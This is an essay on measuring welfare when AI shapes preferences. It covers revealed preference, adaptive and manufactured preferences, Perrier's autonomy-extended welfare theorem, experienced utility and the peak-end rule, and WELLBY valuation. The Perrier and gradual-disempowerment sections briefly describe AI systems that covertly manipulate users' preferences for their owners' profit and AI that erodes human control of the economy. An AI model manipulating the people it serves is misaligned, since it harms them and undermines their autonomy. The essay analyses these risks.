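# Measuring Welfare Without Preferences in Economies Shaped by AI

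## Why satisfied preferences are a doubtful yardstick when AI shapes them

Welfare economics studies how well off people are, and whether a change in policy, prices or technology would leave them better off. Its usual measure is preference satisfaction, which counts a person as better off the more fully their preferences are met. Economists usually infer those preferences from what people choose and what they would pay. This works fairly well for valuing a bridge or a bus route, where people's wants exist before the project does. It works less well when the thing being evaluated also helps form those wants, as a recommendation system or a chatbot can. Other measures of welfare start from how life feels, how people rate their own lives, what they are able to do and be, or a list of things thought good for anyone.

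### Reading welfare from choices

When a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and buys one, economists who follow Paul Samuelson infer that she prefers it. They call this revealed preference. Willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for something, expresses the size of a preference in money. The buyer's surplus is that amount minus the price, and a cost-benefit analysis adds up such gains and losses across everyone a policy affects.

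The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen reviewed the reasons for treating satisfied preferences as evidence of welfare in his Tanner Lectures, *The Standard of Living* (1985). A. C. Pigou, an early theorist of welfare economics, thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He treated demand as good evidence of them because people mostly desire goods in proportion to the satisfaction they expect. He allowed one important exception, that people are bad at weighing satisfactions far in the future. Samuelson's test needed only a person's own preference ranking. It counted the person's real income as higher with one batch of goods than another if the person ranked that batch higher. Pigou had used a similar test to compare one person's income in two periods, on the condition that the person's tastes "are taken as fixed".

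Sen shows that satisfied preferences can be a poor measure of welfare even when tastes are fixed. Suppose a person ranks bundles of goods the same way in two periods but gets less out of every bundle in the second. If their second-period bundle ranks higher than their first, their standard of living has risen by Samuelson's test, yet they may enjoy it less than they enjoyed the lower-ranked bundle before. AI products raise the harder case, in which the ranking itself changes.

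### What the first welfare theorem takes as given

The best-known argument for trusting markets with people's welfare is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, supply matches demand while everyone takes prices as given and buys the best bundle they can afford. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem assumes that everything relevant to welfare has a price (complete markets) and that, for each person, some small change to their bundle would always be an improvement.

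The proof starts by supposing that some other feasible outcome would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than she can spend at current prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as the old one, since anyone who could get something equally good for less could use the savings to do better still. The new bundles together therefore cost more than the present ones. But firms are already producing the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the alternative is not feasible.

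Every step of the theorem's proof compares bundles by a fixed ranking. Economists have always acknowledged that the theorem does not address fairness. It also does not address where the rankings came from.

Now suppose a person's ranking of two bundles changes. At first they score bundle P at 8 and bundle Q at 6, but after months of using an AI product, they score P at 5 and Q at 9.

| | Bundle P | Bundle Q | Moving from P to Q |
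|---|---|---|---|
| Old preferences | 8 | 6 | loss of 2 |
| New preferences | 5 | 9 | gain of 4 |

If the person now moves from P to Q, they are worse off by their old scores and better off, by a larger amount, by their new ones. Choice data cannot settle which is right, because the person chooses P under the old preferences and Q under the new ones, and a market could serve both choices efficiently. Comparing 9 with 8 doesn't settle it either, because that assumes the old and new scores share a scale, and choices show only how the person ranks the options.

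The numbers also don't show how the change happened. The person may have learned something about Q from the product, or the product may have weakened their liking for P because its owner sells Q.

### Adaptive and manufactured preferences

Philosophers and economists worried about the origin of preferences long before AI, mostly with poverty in mind. An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk or shifted to fit poor circumstances. Sen describes someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content, and doubts that anyone could believe such a person is doing well. Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (online edition 2010) makes the point with Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks so only because he expects to go without, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him. Yet a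 utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would find no loss in doing so.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes talking with severely malnourished women outside Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they became much more discontented and began to press the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. Judged by contentment alone, the programme would have looked like a failure, but the women were pleased with the improvements and would not have gone back.

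Nussbaum uses such cases to argue for a position between two extremes. "Subjective welfarism" treats all existing preferences as equally good grounds for policy, which leaves no way to criticise the conditions that produced them. "Platonism" ignores what people want, and so disregards what they have learned from their own lives.

Writers disagree about what makes a preference adaptive. Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster describes only a psychological process, in which people unconsciously escape the discomfort of wanting what they cannot have. Serene Khader also uses an outside standard. On her definition, an adaptive preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions hostile to that flourishing, and probably would not have formed in better ones. It is uncertain how common such preferences are. Robeyns cites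 Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education did so. She also cites David Clark, who found only limited support for the adaptation argument in development research. Outsiders easily mistake a hard constraint or a sensible trade-off for an adaptive preference.

A manufactured preference is one that a system produces or strengthens and then profits from satisfying. Adaptation to deprivation makes people ask for too little, so their choices understate what they lack. Manufacture distorts the economist's evidence in the opposite direction. People want more of a particular thing, so their willingness to pay and the measured surplus both rise, though the product may be no better. Pigou's inference from desire to satisfaction then fails, because the desire has been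 raised without necessarily raising the satisfaction. Someone also gains from manufacturing a preference, which need not be true of deprivation. Keyun Ruan, in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), describes the danger as a system that becomes highly effective at satisfying wants it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Ruan's article is a conceptual review and does not measure how often this happens.

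Limited options and product design can both shape the same person's preferences. Someone with little company may settle for a chatbot because nothing better is available, and the chatbot's design may then deepen the attachment.

Outside influence alone does not make a manufactured preference objectionable. The programme in Andhra Pradesh deliberately changed what the women wanted. It differs from the AI vendor's case because the government did not profit from the new demands, which brought it more complaints, and because the women could check what they had learned against their own health.

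### Perrier's restatement of the theorem

In *Post-AGI Economies: Autonomy and the First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2026), Elija Perrier tries to build these concerns into the theorem itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can act in the economy with some independence. In the classical theorem, a person's welfare depends on the goods they consume. Perrier writes welfare as W(x, r, s), where x is ordinary goods, r is autonomy rights (what a person may choose and under what protections), and s is the state of the surrounding institutions, including the rules on manipulation, liability, verification and acting on another's behalf.

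The extra terms are there because Perrier holds that satisfying an induced preference is not worth the same to a person as satisfying one they formed themselves. The theorem assumes this without proving it. A critic who thinks a preference's origin makes no difference to the value of satisfying it could reject the assumption, but would still have to say which row of the table above to use.

Given the larger definition of welfare, an equilibrium is efficient if seven conditions hold. Three of them carry over or extend standard assumptions: it is settled before trade begins whose welfare counts, everyone takes prices as given and chooses the best they can afford, and some small change would always improve a person's position. The other four concern what AI might disturb:

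- Every right that matters to welfare has a price, or institutions assign or protect it.
- An AI system that chooses for someone either pursues that person's welfare or has its divergence from it corrected through an explicit cost.
- No one can manipulate another's autonomy, beliefs or preference formation unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it.
- Buyers can rely on the provenance, quality, liability and alignment of what they buy.

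With these in place, the proof is the same as before, except that bundles now contain rights as well as goods. The result reduces to the classical theorem if every AI system is a mere tool, rights do not vary, and verification is complete.

Perrier calls a breach of the manipulation condition an autonomy externality. An ordinary externality is a harm to someone outside a transaction, such as smoke drifting over a neighbour's washing. In an autonomy externality, the harm comes through attention, beliefs or the formation of preferences. Perrier's example is an AI firm that sells a service and also runs a technology that influences its customers' attention and wants. The market for the service clears, perhaps at a low price, but customers can still lose because the firm is taking something from them that has no price.

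An AI assistant that misjudges someone's welfare is an easier problem than one that manipulates their preferences. Suppose an agent shops for someone using its own estimate of their welfare. Perrier shows that, if estimated and real welfare are on the same scale and some regularity assumptions hold, the loss from letting the agent choose is at most twice the largest error in its estimate. If the agent is never wrong by more than 1 point, the person loses at most 2. Here the person's real welfare is fixed, so the agent's error can be measured against it. The paper gives no such bound for manipulation, and it is hard to see how it could without a fixed standard.

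In a companion paper, *Post-AGI Economies: Superposition and the Second Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2026), Perrier tries to separate manipulation from ordinary changes of mind. In this account, a rule turns a person's history into their preferences. Manipulation occurs when another agent's action alters that rule, changing which of the things they can afford the person prefers, and nobody has anticipated, priced, compensated or governed the shift. A change is benign if it comes from public information or the person's own "admissible" learning, or if the person still wants nothing else within their budget. The move from P to Q could be either manipulation or a benign change. The distinction depends heavily on what counts as "admissible", which would be especially hard to decide for a personalised AI tutor, because it teaches and steers at once.

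One objection is that autonomy is just another thing people want, so it can be included in their preferences. Perrier agrees, as long as those preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation, but replies that autonomy is also a condition under which people form preferences in the first place. A second objection is that economists already know about externalities, bad agents and hidden information. Perrier concedes this too, but argues that the problem is one of scale, because these failures matter more when firms can make shaping preferences an engineering goal.

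The theorem's conditions are sufficient for efficiency, so when one fails, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient market outcome, though the outcome may still be efficient. The standard remedy is a tax on the manipulator equal to the marginal harm. Whoever sets the tax must know how much W has fallen. They cannot learn that from the choices of the people whose preferences have been altered, so they need other evidence.

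### When human demand steers less of the economy

Human preferences, shaped or not, may also come to matter less, which is a second threat to the usual yardstick. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and buying, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and labour receives about 60% of GDP. If AI replaces human work, wages and spending power shrink, and both kinds of influence weaken without a sudden machine takeover. GDP could keep rising throughout, which would hide the change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues also define a well-aligned society as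 one that gives people what they want, yet they expect AI to reshape culture. A population whose wants had changed along with the system could look well served by that definition while it lost control.

### Three theories of what makes a life go well

Looking for other evidence of welfare means deciding what welfare is. Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) divides the theories into three kinds, and this division is still standard. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils their desires. On objective-list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity and being a good parent among the good things, and being deceived and being manipulated among the bad.

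Preference satisfaction is a desire-fulfilment theory, and Parfit tested such theories with a case that now resembles a manufactured preference. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an intense desire for another dose, and you will always have a free supply. The dose gives no pleasure, and the desire hurts only if it goes unmet. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires, with stronger ones counting for more, the injection has improved your life. Parfit finds this implausible, as most readers will.

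A preference-based measure of welfare can't simply ignore every desire a person would rather not have. People in agony would rather not have their desire for the pain to stop, yet that desire plainly counts. Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. You would rather not be addicted to a drug, both before the first injection and after it, so on this view satisfying your cravings doesn't make your life better. But this works only if you still object to the addiction once you have it. It wouldn't rule out a drug, or a product, that also made people glad to be hooked.

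The capability approach, which Sen developed and Nussbaum extended, does not fit neatly into this division. It assesses people by what they are able to do and be. A list of important capabilities can look like an objective list, especially in Nussbaum's version, but Robeyns notes that the approach sometimes amounts to a desire-fulfilment account. If a community draws up its own list, people long used to low expectations may leave off things they have stopped hoping for, so the list can still reflect adaptive preferences.

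### Overriding choices, and what to ask of any standard

A measure that departs from people's preferences can be used to justify paternalism, which means overriding or interfering with their choices for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because of a belief that it will benefit them.

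Paternalism about means, which Dworkin calls weak paternalism, accepts a person's goals and corrects how they pursue them. A seat belt law does this for a driver who cares more about safety than convenience. Paternalism about ends, or strong paternalism, rejects the goal itself. A helmet law does this to a motorcyclist who has the facts right but values the wind in his hair more than safety. Telling the two apart requires knowing the person's ends, which become unclear when a product has altered them. Holding our AI user to P serves the user's old ends but overrides the new ones, so it could count as either kind.

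Restricting a company differs from restricting its customers, but it can still be paternalistic. Dworkin counts a ban on making cigarettes as paternalism, because informed smokers accept the harm, but not a ban on polluting the air. A ban on covert manipulation looks more like the ban on pollution, since people cannot accept an influence they do not know about. When such bans are justified is a separate question, and it is hard to answer without some standard of what is good for people.

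Welfare standards differ in the evidence they use, what they miss and whose judgement they replace. Preference satisfaction relies on choices and willingness to pay, which are plentiful, cheap to collect and individually hard to fake. It misses where preferences came from, and it gives little weight to people with little money. It leaves people to judge their own lives only if their preferences are their own. When a firm has trained its customers to want what it sells, an economist who measures welfare by their purchases is relying partly on the firm's judgement.

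## Experienced utility: adding up how life feels moment by moment

If a firm can train its customers to want what it sells, an economist could measure how they feel instead of what they want. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the word "utility" for pleasure and pain themselves. Later economists used it for the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call this later notion decision utility. They call Bentham's notion experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels while someone lives through it. They argue that researchers can measure experienced utility directly, and that choices are a worse guide to it than economists assume.

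They illustrate the gap with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so every morning he is indifferent between the two. Anyone inferring his welfare from his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good for him.

### From moments to a total

The theory starts from instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a single moment. Remembered utility is a person's judgment of an episode after it ends. Total utility is the sum an observer could calculate from a complete record of the moments. During a painful medical procedure, for example, a patient's minute-by-minute reports give instant utility, and her rating afterwards gives remembered utility. Her willingness to go through it again reveals decision utility. Ideally, all of these would agree.

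Kahneman and colleagues argue that private feelings can be measured, which economists had long denied. Loudness and warmth are private too, they point out, yet psychologists measure both, because people's reports vary with the physical stimulus in similar ways. Their method also requires a fixed zero, a state that feels neither good nor bad, and they think temperature offers a parallel. If you put one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold, so the same neutral feeling can occur at different temperatures.

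Three axioms then govern how moments combine:

- Adding a neutral stretch to a record leaves its total utility unchanged.
- Improving any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch with another that has a higher total raises the total of the whole record, whatever comes before or after.

The third axiom makes the theory separable, meaning that the value of one stretch of experience does not depend on the stretches before and after it. The theory applies this axiom to feelings. It would be false of activities, since a hard walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk. When the walk is valued by how it feels, that value already reflects the walker's tired legs.

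The theory is time-neutral because its record of a person's experience includes how long each level of feeling lasts but not when it occurs. An hour at a given level counts the same whether it happens this week or in twenty years. Economists usually allow people to discount the future, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that discounting reflects the viewpoint of someone making a choice, to whom the present seems especially important, whereas the total is not calculated from any such viewpoint.

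If u(t) is instant utility at time t, the axioms hold (given a technical condition on continuity) exactly when total utility ranks records by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where v is a function that never falls as feeling improves and gives a neutral moment the value zero. The proof cuts a period into equal slices and treats feeling as constant within each. Separability allows the total to take the form of a sum, with one term for each slice. At this stage each slice could still have its own scale, so that a pleasant hour on Monday counted for more than the same hour on Friday. The axiom about neutral stretches rules that out, because a pleasant hour followed by a neutral one must have the same total as a neutral hour followed by the pleasant one. All the slices therefore share one scale, and as they get thinner the sum becomes an integral.

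The function v matters because the ratings only put moments in order. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, gives the example of a planner who judges one minute of pain at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3. The planner must then make v(−5) twice v(−3), although 5 is not twice 3. If equal steps on the scale stand for equal differences in feeling, v is unnecessary and the total is the integral of u. Most practical uses of the theory calculate the total this way, which requires a fourth axiom, that raising two records by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which one is better.

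### How memory misleads choice

According to these axioms, adding a period of pain to an episode cannot improve it. Kahneman et al. (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people choose accordingly. Volunteers held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most people still found painful. Half did the short trial first. The experimenters then told all the volunteers that they would have to repeat one of the trials and let them choose which.

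Of the 32 people in the main experiment, 22 chose the longer trial. Their pain ratings, on a scale from 0 to 14, help explain why. For 21 of the 32, the pain eased noticeably in the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of these 21 chose the longer trial, compared with only five of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment with 37 new people, who gave no ratings, 65% chose the longer trial.

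The volunteers remembered how long the trials lasted, and they took their hands out as soon as they could, so they were not seeking pain. When researchers showed people a long and a short pain profile side by side, almost everyone preferred the short one. This is good evidence that the volunteers had made a mistake by their own standards. They compared their memories of the two trials and chose the one they disliked less.

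When people look back on an episode, they judge it by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last, a pattern called the peak-end rule. The episode's length hardly affects their judgment, which is called duration neglect. Both patterns appeared among patients in Toronto who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The average of the worst and final ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the patients' later ratings of total pain. The length of the procedure, which varied widely around an average of 23 minutes, had a correlation of 0.03 with those later ratings.

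Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the finding in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the procedure longer but its ending milder. These patients rated the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10 for pain, against 2.5 in the control group, and later rated the whole procedure at 4.4 for discomfort, against 4.9.

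The effect on patients' behaviour was much less certain. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the longer-procedure group and 48% of the control group returned for another colonoscopy, a gap that chance could easily produce. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, reasons for the examination and findings (odds ratio 1.41, P = 0.038). Average pain predicted patients' memories better than peak or final pain did alone, with a correlation of 0.56 against 0.44 and 0.33. Those memories reflected how much the procedure hurt fairly well, but barely reflected how long it lasted.

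Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled the research and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. But the effect weakens some three to seven weeks after the event, according to the review of earlier work in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*. When people in three national samples judged a whole day, the time-weighted average of their feelings best predicted their judgment, and the day's ending barely mattered. The case against relying on memory is therefore strong for short, intense episodes and weaker for an ordinary day, which is closer to how people use most AI products.

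People make errors in predicting how they will feel as well as in remembering how they felt. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants could not foresee how their taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of daily exposure.

### Recording feelings in daily life

People can't turn a dial all day outside a laboratory, so experience sampling uses a device that asks them several times a day where they are, what they are doing, who is with them and how they feel. Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, cite evidence that the feelings people report are related to physical measures. In one study, 228 people rated their happiness every 20 minutes through a working day and gave samples of the stress hormone cortisol every two hours. Happier people had lower cortisol, and levels in the happiest and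 least happy fifths differed by about 32%.

Experience sampling is hard to run on large populations, so Kahneman, Krueger and three colleagues devised the Day Reconstruction Method. Respondents divide the previous day into episodes. For each episode, they note what they were doing and with whom, and rate feelings such as happiness, worry and anger from 0 to 6. The method still relies on memory, but only of particular episodes from the day before. When the researchers tried it on 909 working women in Texas, reported tiredness rose and fell over the day almost exactly as it had in a separate experience-sampling study. This match is encouraging, though tiredness may be easier to reconstruct than loneliness or shame.

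The cheapest option is to ask about yesterday as a whole. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises national statistical offices, recommends asking how much of the previous day people felt happy, worried, calm or sad, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("all of the time"). Any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the answers are useful only when averaged over many people. The OECD advises against these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and would prefer at least 5,000. Subtracting the average negative score from the average positive score gives an affect balance between −10 and +10. Because the scale measures how often people had a feeling, mild worry all day scores worse than an hour of terror. Where a country already runs a time-use survey, the OECD suggests asking people to rate each activity in their diary from −3 (very unpleasant)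 to +3 (very pleasant).

### Two ways to sum up a day

Even if feelings are recorded perfectly, adding up the scores assumes that people use the scale in the same way, and one person's 4 may be another's 6. Kahneman and Krueger propose the U-index to avoid this problem. It is the share of time a person spends in unpleasant episodes, defined as those in which the strongest feeling is negative. Two people with the same feelings will get the same result even if one uses only the middle of the scale and the other uses all of it, as long as each applies the scale consistently to good and bad feelings.

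The choice of summary measure can change which of two days ranks higher. Suppose each day has 16 waking hours, each hour is scored by net feeling, and the strongest feeling is negative only in hours with a negative score.

| | Hours | Net total | U-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 12 at +4, 4 at −3 | 48 − 12 = 36 | 4 ÷ 16 = 25% |
| Day two | 16 at +2 | 32 | 0% |

Day one has the higher total, but day two has no unpleasant time. Each summary leaves out something that matters. If the four bad hours of day one were at −10, its total would fall to 8 but its U-index would still be 25%. Kahneman and Krueger acknowledge this loss of information and compare the U-index to a poverty rate, which measures how many people are poor but not how poor they are.

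The net total also depends on the assumption that an hour at −3 cancels an hour at +3, but the function v need not treat them that way. If bad hours count for more than 4/3 of their scores, day two comes out ahead (at exactly 4/3, day one's total is 48 − 16 = 32, a tie). Somebody has to decide how much misery a given amount of pleasure makes up for, because the ratings don't measure that. Using the U-index in effect means assuming that no amount of pleasure makes up for any misery.

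Among the Texan women, the U-index averaged 17.7%, or just under three hours of a 16-hour day. A tenth of the women accounted for 38% of all the unpleasant time, so a government that wanted to lower the index might do better to treat depression than to make most people's evenings slightly more enjoyable.

### Does the order of feelings matter?

Mitrouchev argues against separability with an example in which the order of a football game and a beer changes their total score. If the football comes first, it scores 6 and the beer scores 7, for a total of 13. If the beer comes first, it scores 5 and the football scores −3, because running on a full stomach is unpleasant, and the total is 2.

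But this does not contradict the axiom, because the feelings have changed. Separability would fail only if a 6 followed by a 7 were worth more or less than a 7 followed by a 6. The example does show that a planner cannot rearrange people's days based on average scores for activities and assume the scores will stay the same. Mitrouchev suggests applying separability only to episodes far enough apart not to affect each other, which would be a sensible rule for anyone working with activity averages.

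Whole lives are a harder case for the integral. Imagine one life that starts in misery and ends in contentment, and another with the same moments in reverse order. The integral is the same for both, yet many people would rather have the life that improves. A defender can answer that hope, relief and regret are feelings, so the record already includes them. Someone who accepts this and still prefers the improving life cares about its shape as well as how it feels, so the dispute is now about whether feelings are all that matter rather than how to add them up.

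Time neutrality is easier to defend. Mitrouchev objects that a person might simply give more weight to evenings with his cat than to mornings getting up for work. Parfit responded to this sort of preference by imagining a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. The date gives him no reason to prefer the worse pain. If the evenings with the cat feel better, their scores are already higher, so they don't need extra weight.

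Feelings can also adapt to bad circumstances, much as preferences do. Kahneman and Krueger describe an experience-sampling study in which people on dialysis for kidney failure had an average mood through the day that did not differ significantly from that of a healthy comparison group. If this is right, outsiders overestimate how miserable such patients are. But a measure of mood would record almost no loss from the disease, though the patients had lost health and many hours of freedom. Measuring feelings instead of preferences therefore doesn't fully solve the problem Sen raised about contented people in terrible conditions.

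### The experience machine and Kahneman's change of mind

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, challenges the idea that feelings are all that matter. The machine would give you the most pleasurable experiences possible while your body floated in a tank. Nozick thought we have three reasons not to plug in. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is hardly any kind of person. And the machine would confine us to a reality made by people, with no contact with anything deeper.

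A committed hedonist can dismiss our reluctance to plug in as just another preference, but this reply is weaker than it looks. Hedonists distrust preferences as evidence of welfare, and people may be bad at imagining life in the machine, as they are at predicting their taste for yogurt. But the cold-water volunteers' choice looks like a mistake because other people, asked to choose between hypothetical profiles of a long and a short trial, almost always picked the short one. Nozick's readers already know that the machine would feel better, and many refuse it anyway, so a mistake about feelings can't explain their refusal.

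Kahneman and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their theory to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant test. That judgment is easy to accept for a colonoscopy, which people don't undergo for its meaning, but much harder to accept for a friendship or a career. The theory includes no way to tell which cases qualify.

In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, Kahneman said he had become convinced that people want to be satisfied with the story they tell about their lives, not happy in the sense he had studied. He still thought moment-to-moment happiness was important, but said "most people aren't interested" in it. In 2005 he and the economist Robert Sugden had already suggested that a life might be less a flow of experiences than a growing stock of memories, like a photograph album. If so, people who choose a holiday partly for what they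 will remember are not making a mistake.

Mitrouchev goes further, arguing that if remembered utility is what counts, and people choose by what they remember, then choices may be a good measure of welfare after all. He cites a 2017 study by Akay and colleagues, who compared British households' preferences with their reported well-being and found the two very similar on average.

Going back to choices on these grounds has two problems. People's interest in their life story shows what they want, but that settles what is good for them only if the preference-satisfaction view is right. The original theory also counts memories, because the pleasure of looking back at photographs adds to the integral for as long as it lasts. The theory adds nothing more for a good memory that the person rarely revisits, and this seems to be the real disagreement between the earlier and later Kahneman. For the British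 households, agreement on average is reassuring about ordinary choices, but it doesn't show that the two would still agree after a company had set out to change what people want.

The colonoscopy trial gave patients better memories of the procedure by adding a little discomfort, and *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* treats this as a problem in medical ethics. A doctor who judges by the sum of moment-by-moment experience should remove the instrument at once, but one who cares about memory, or about getting patients to come back for cancer screening, may have a reason to wait.

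### What the measure would approve

Experienced utility handles some manufactured preferences well. A product that people crave but do not enjoy raises their willingness to pay without making any moment feel better, so it adds nothing to experienced utility. The same is true of Parfit's addictive drug, which gives no pleasure. A product can even lower experienced utility when its users have no regrets. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that some addicts are content with their addiction because they remember short, intense pleasures and neglect the long stretches of mild discomfort between them. A record of every hour would include that discomfort.

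Now suppose AI systems produce films, games and companions that people really do enjoy, made to each person's taste at almost no cost. The Texan data give a rough idea of how the time people spend on them would score on this measure. Net affect here is the average rating for positive feelings minus the average for negative ones.

| Activity | Net affect | U-index |
|---|---|---|
| Socialising after work | 4.15 | 7.3% |
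| Watching television | 3.65 | 9.5% |
| Childcare | 2.99 | 19.9% |
| Working | 2.68 | 21.1% |

If the new entertainment felt about as good as television, each hour a parent moved to it from childcare would cut her unpleasant time by about six minutes, and each hour moved from paid work would cut it by seven. Both changes would count as improvements on this measure, but moving an hour from socialising with friends would not, since socialising felt better than television.

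These averages are only suggestive. The women chose how to spend their time, and they watched about two hours of television a day, so a sixth hour might feel much worse than the first. A full accounting would also include later loneliness or boredom, and the feelings of the children. Trials in which people give up a product for some weeks are better evidence of what it does to them. But if the pleasant hours stayed pleasant and did no harm to anyone's mood later, the measure would give no reason to object to them, even if the viewers had learned nothing or wrongly believed an AI companion loved them. Cheap enough entertainment of this kind begins to resemble Nozick's machine, except that people would use it for an evening at a time.

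Someone who judges welfare this way overrules the person in several respects. If she remembers a painful hour fondly, what she felt at the time counts instead of her memory. If she would accept years of frustration to finish a book or raise a child, those plans count only through the feelings they bring, and so do her convictions about what a good life requires. Kahneman and colleagues deny that this justifies paternalism. They say their evidence weakens the argument that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them, but that freedom and the danger of abused power are better reasons to leave them alone. The sum also depends on other people's choices. The person reports her moments, but a researcher picks the list of feelings, and a planner decides how many pleasant hours make up for a bad one.

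## Life satisfaction and the wellbeing-adjusted life year

Survey researchers can ask a person to rate her life as a whole instead of adding up how she felt at each moment. She can then give her painful hours, her unfinished book and her children whatever weight she likes. Governments already collect such ratings, and the UK Treasury has assigned them a monetary value, so officials could use them to assess an AI product without inventing a new method.

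### What the surveys ask

The OECD's 2025 guidelines recommend a core module of three questions, which takes about a minute. One is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). On a similar scale, they rate how worthwhile they feel the things they do in life are. They also rate their average physical and psychological pain over the past seven days, from none to the worst imaginable. The pain question is new to the core module.

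The life satisfaction question is meant to elicit a considered judgement rather than a report of mood. Because earlier questions can affect the answer, the OECD recommends placing the module near the start of a survey, just after the demographic questions, and never right after questions about health or household finances. Statisticians should report the average, the spread, and the share of people who score 4 or below. If a survey has room for only one of the three questions, the OECD recommends the one on life satisfaction.

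Close to 90% of OECD member states now measure life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, has asked about it since 2011. Life satisfaction is one of seven headline measures that the ONS updates every quarter. The set draws on UN recommendations for measuring progress beyond GDP.

### Turning a score into money

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Half a point for two years makes one WELLBY, and so does a tenth of a point for ten people for a year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which advises officials on assessing spending proposals, sets a standard value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. In its example, a policy that raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years is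 worth 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person in each year. The Treasury has no standard value for changes in people's feelings or in how worthwhile they find what they do.

The £13,000 figure was still current in mid-2026. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its main appraisal manual, defines the WELLBY and refers readers to the supplementary guidance for its value. In June 2026 an MP asked the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. She cited the 2021 guidance in her reply and announced no new value, as recorded in Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

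HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) calculates the number as the midpoint of two estimates. The lower estimate starts from the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health, which the Treasury valued at £70,158 in 2019 prices. The Treasury assumed that someone with no health problems scores 8 for life satisfaction and that someone indifferent between living and dying scores 1. A healthy year is then worth 7 WELLBYs, so one WELLBY is worth about £10,000 (£70,158 ÷ 7).

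The higher estimate is based on the link between income and life satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of income, with coefficient β, then an extra pound adds β/M points for someone whose income is M, so one point is worth M/β pounds. The Treasury used average earnings of £30,673 and a coefficient of 1.96, which gives £15,615, and rounded this to £16,000. The coefficient was originally 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the Treasury multiplied it by 11/7, the ratio of the numbers of answer options. Matching the endpoints of the two scales would mean multiplying by 10/6 instead, which gives about £14,700.

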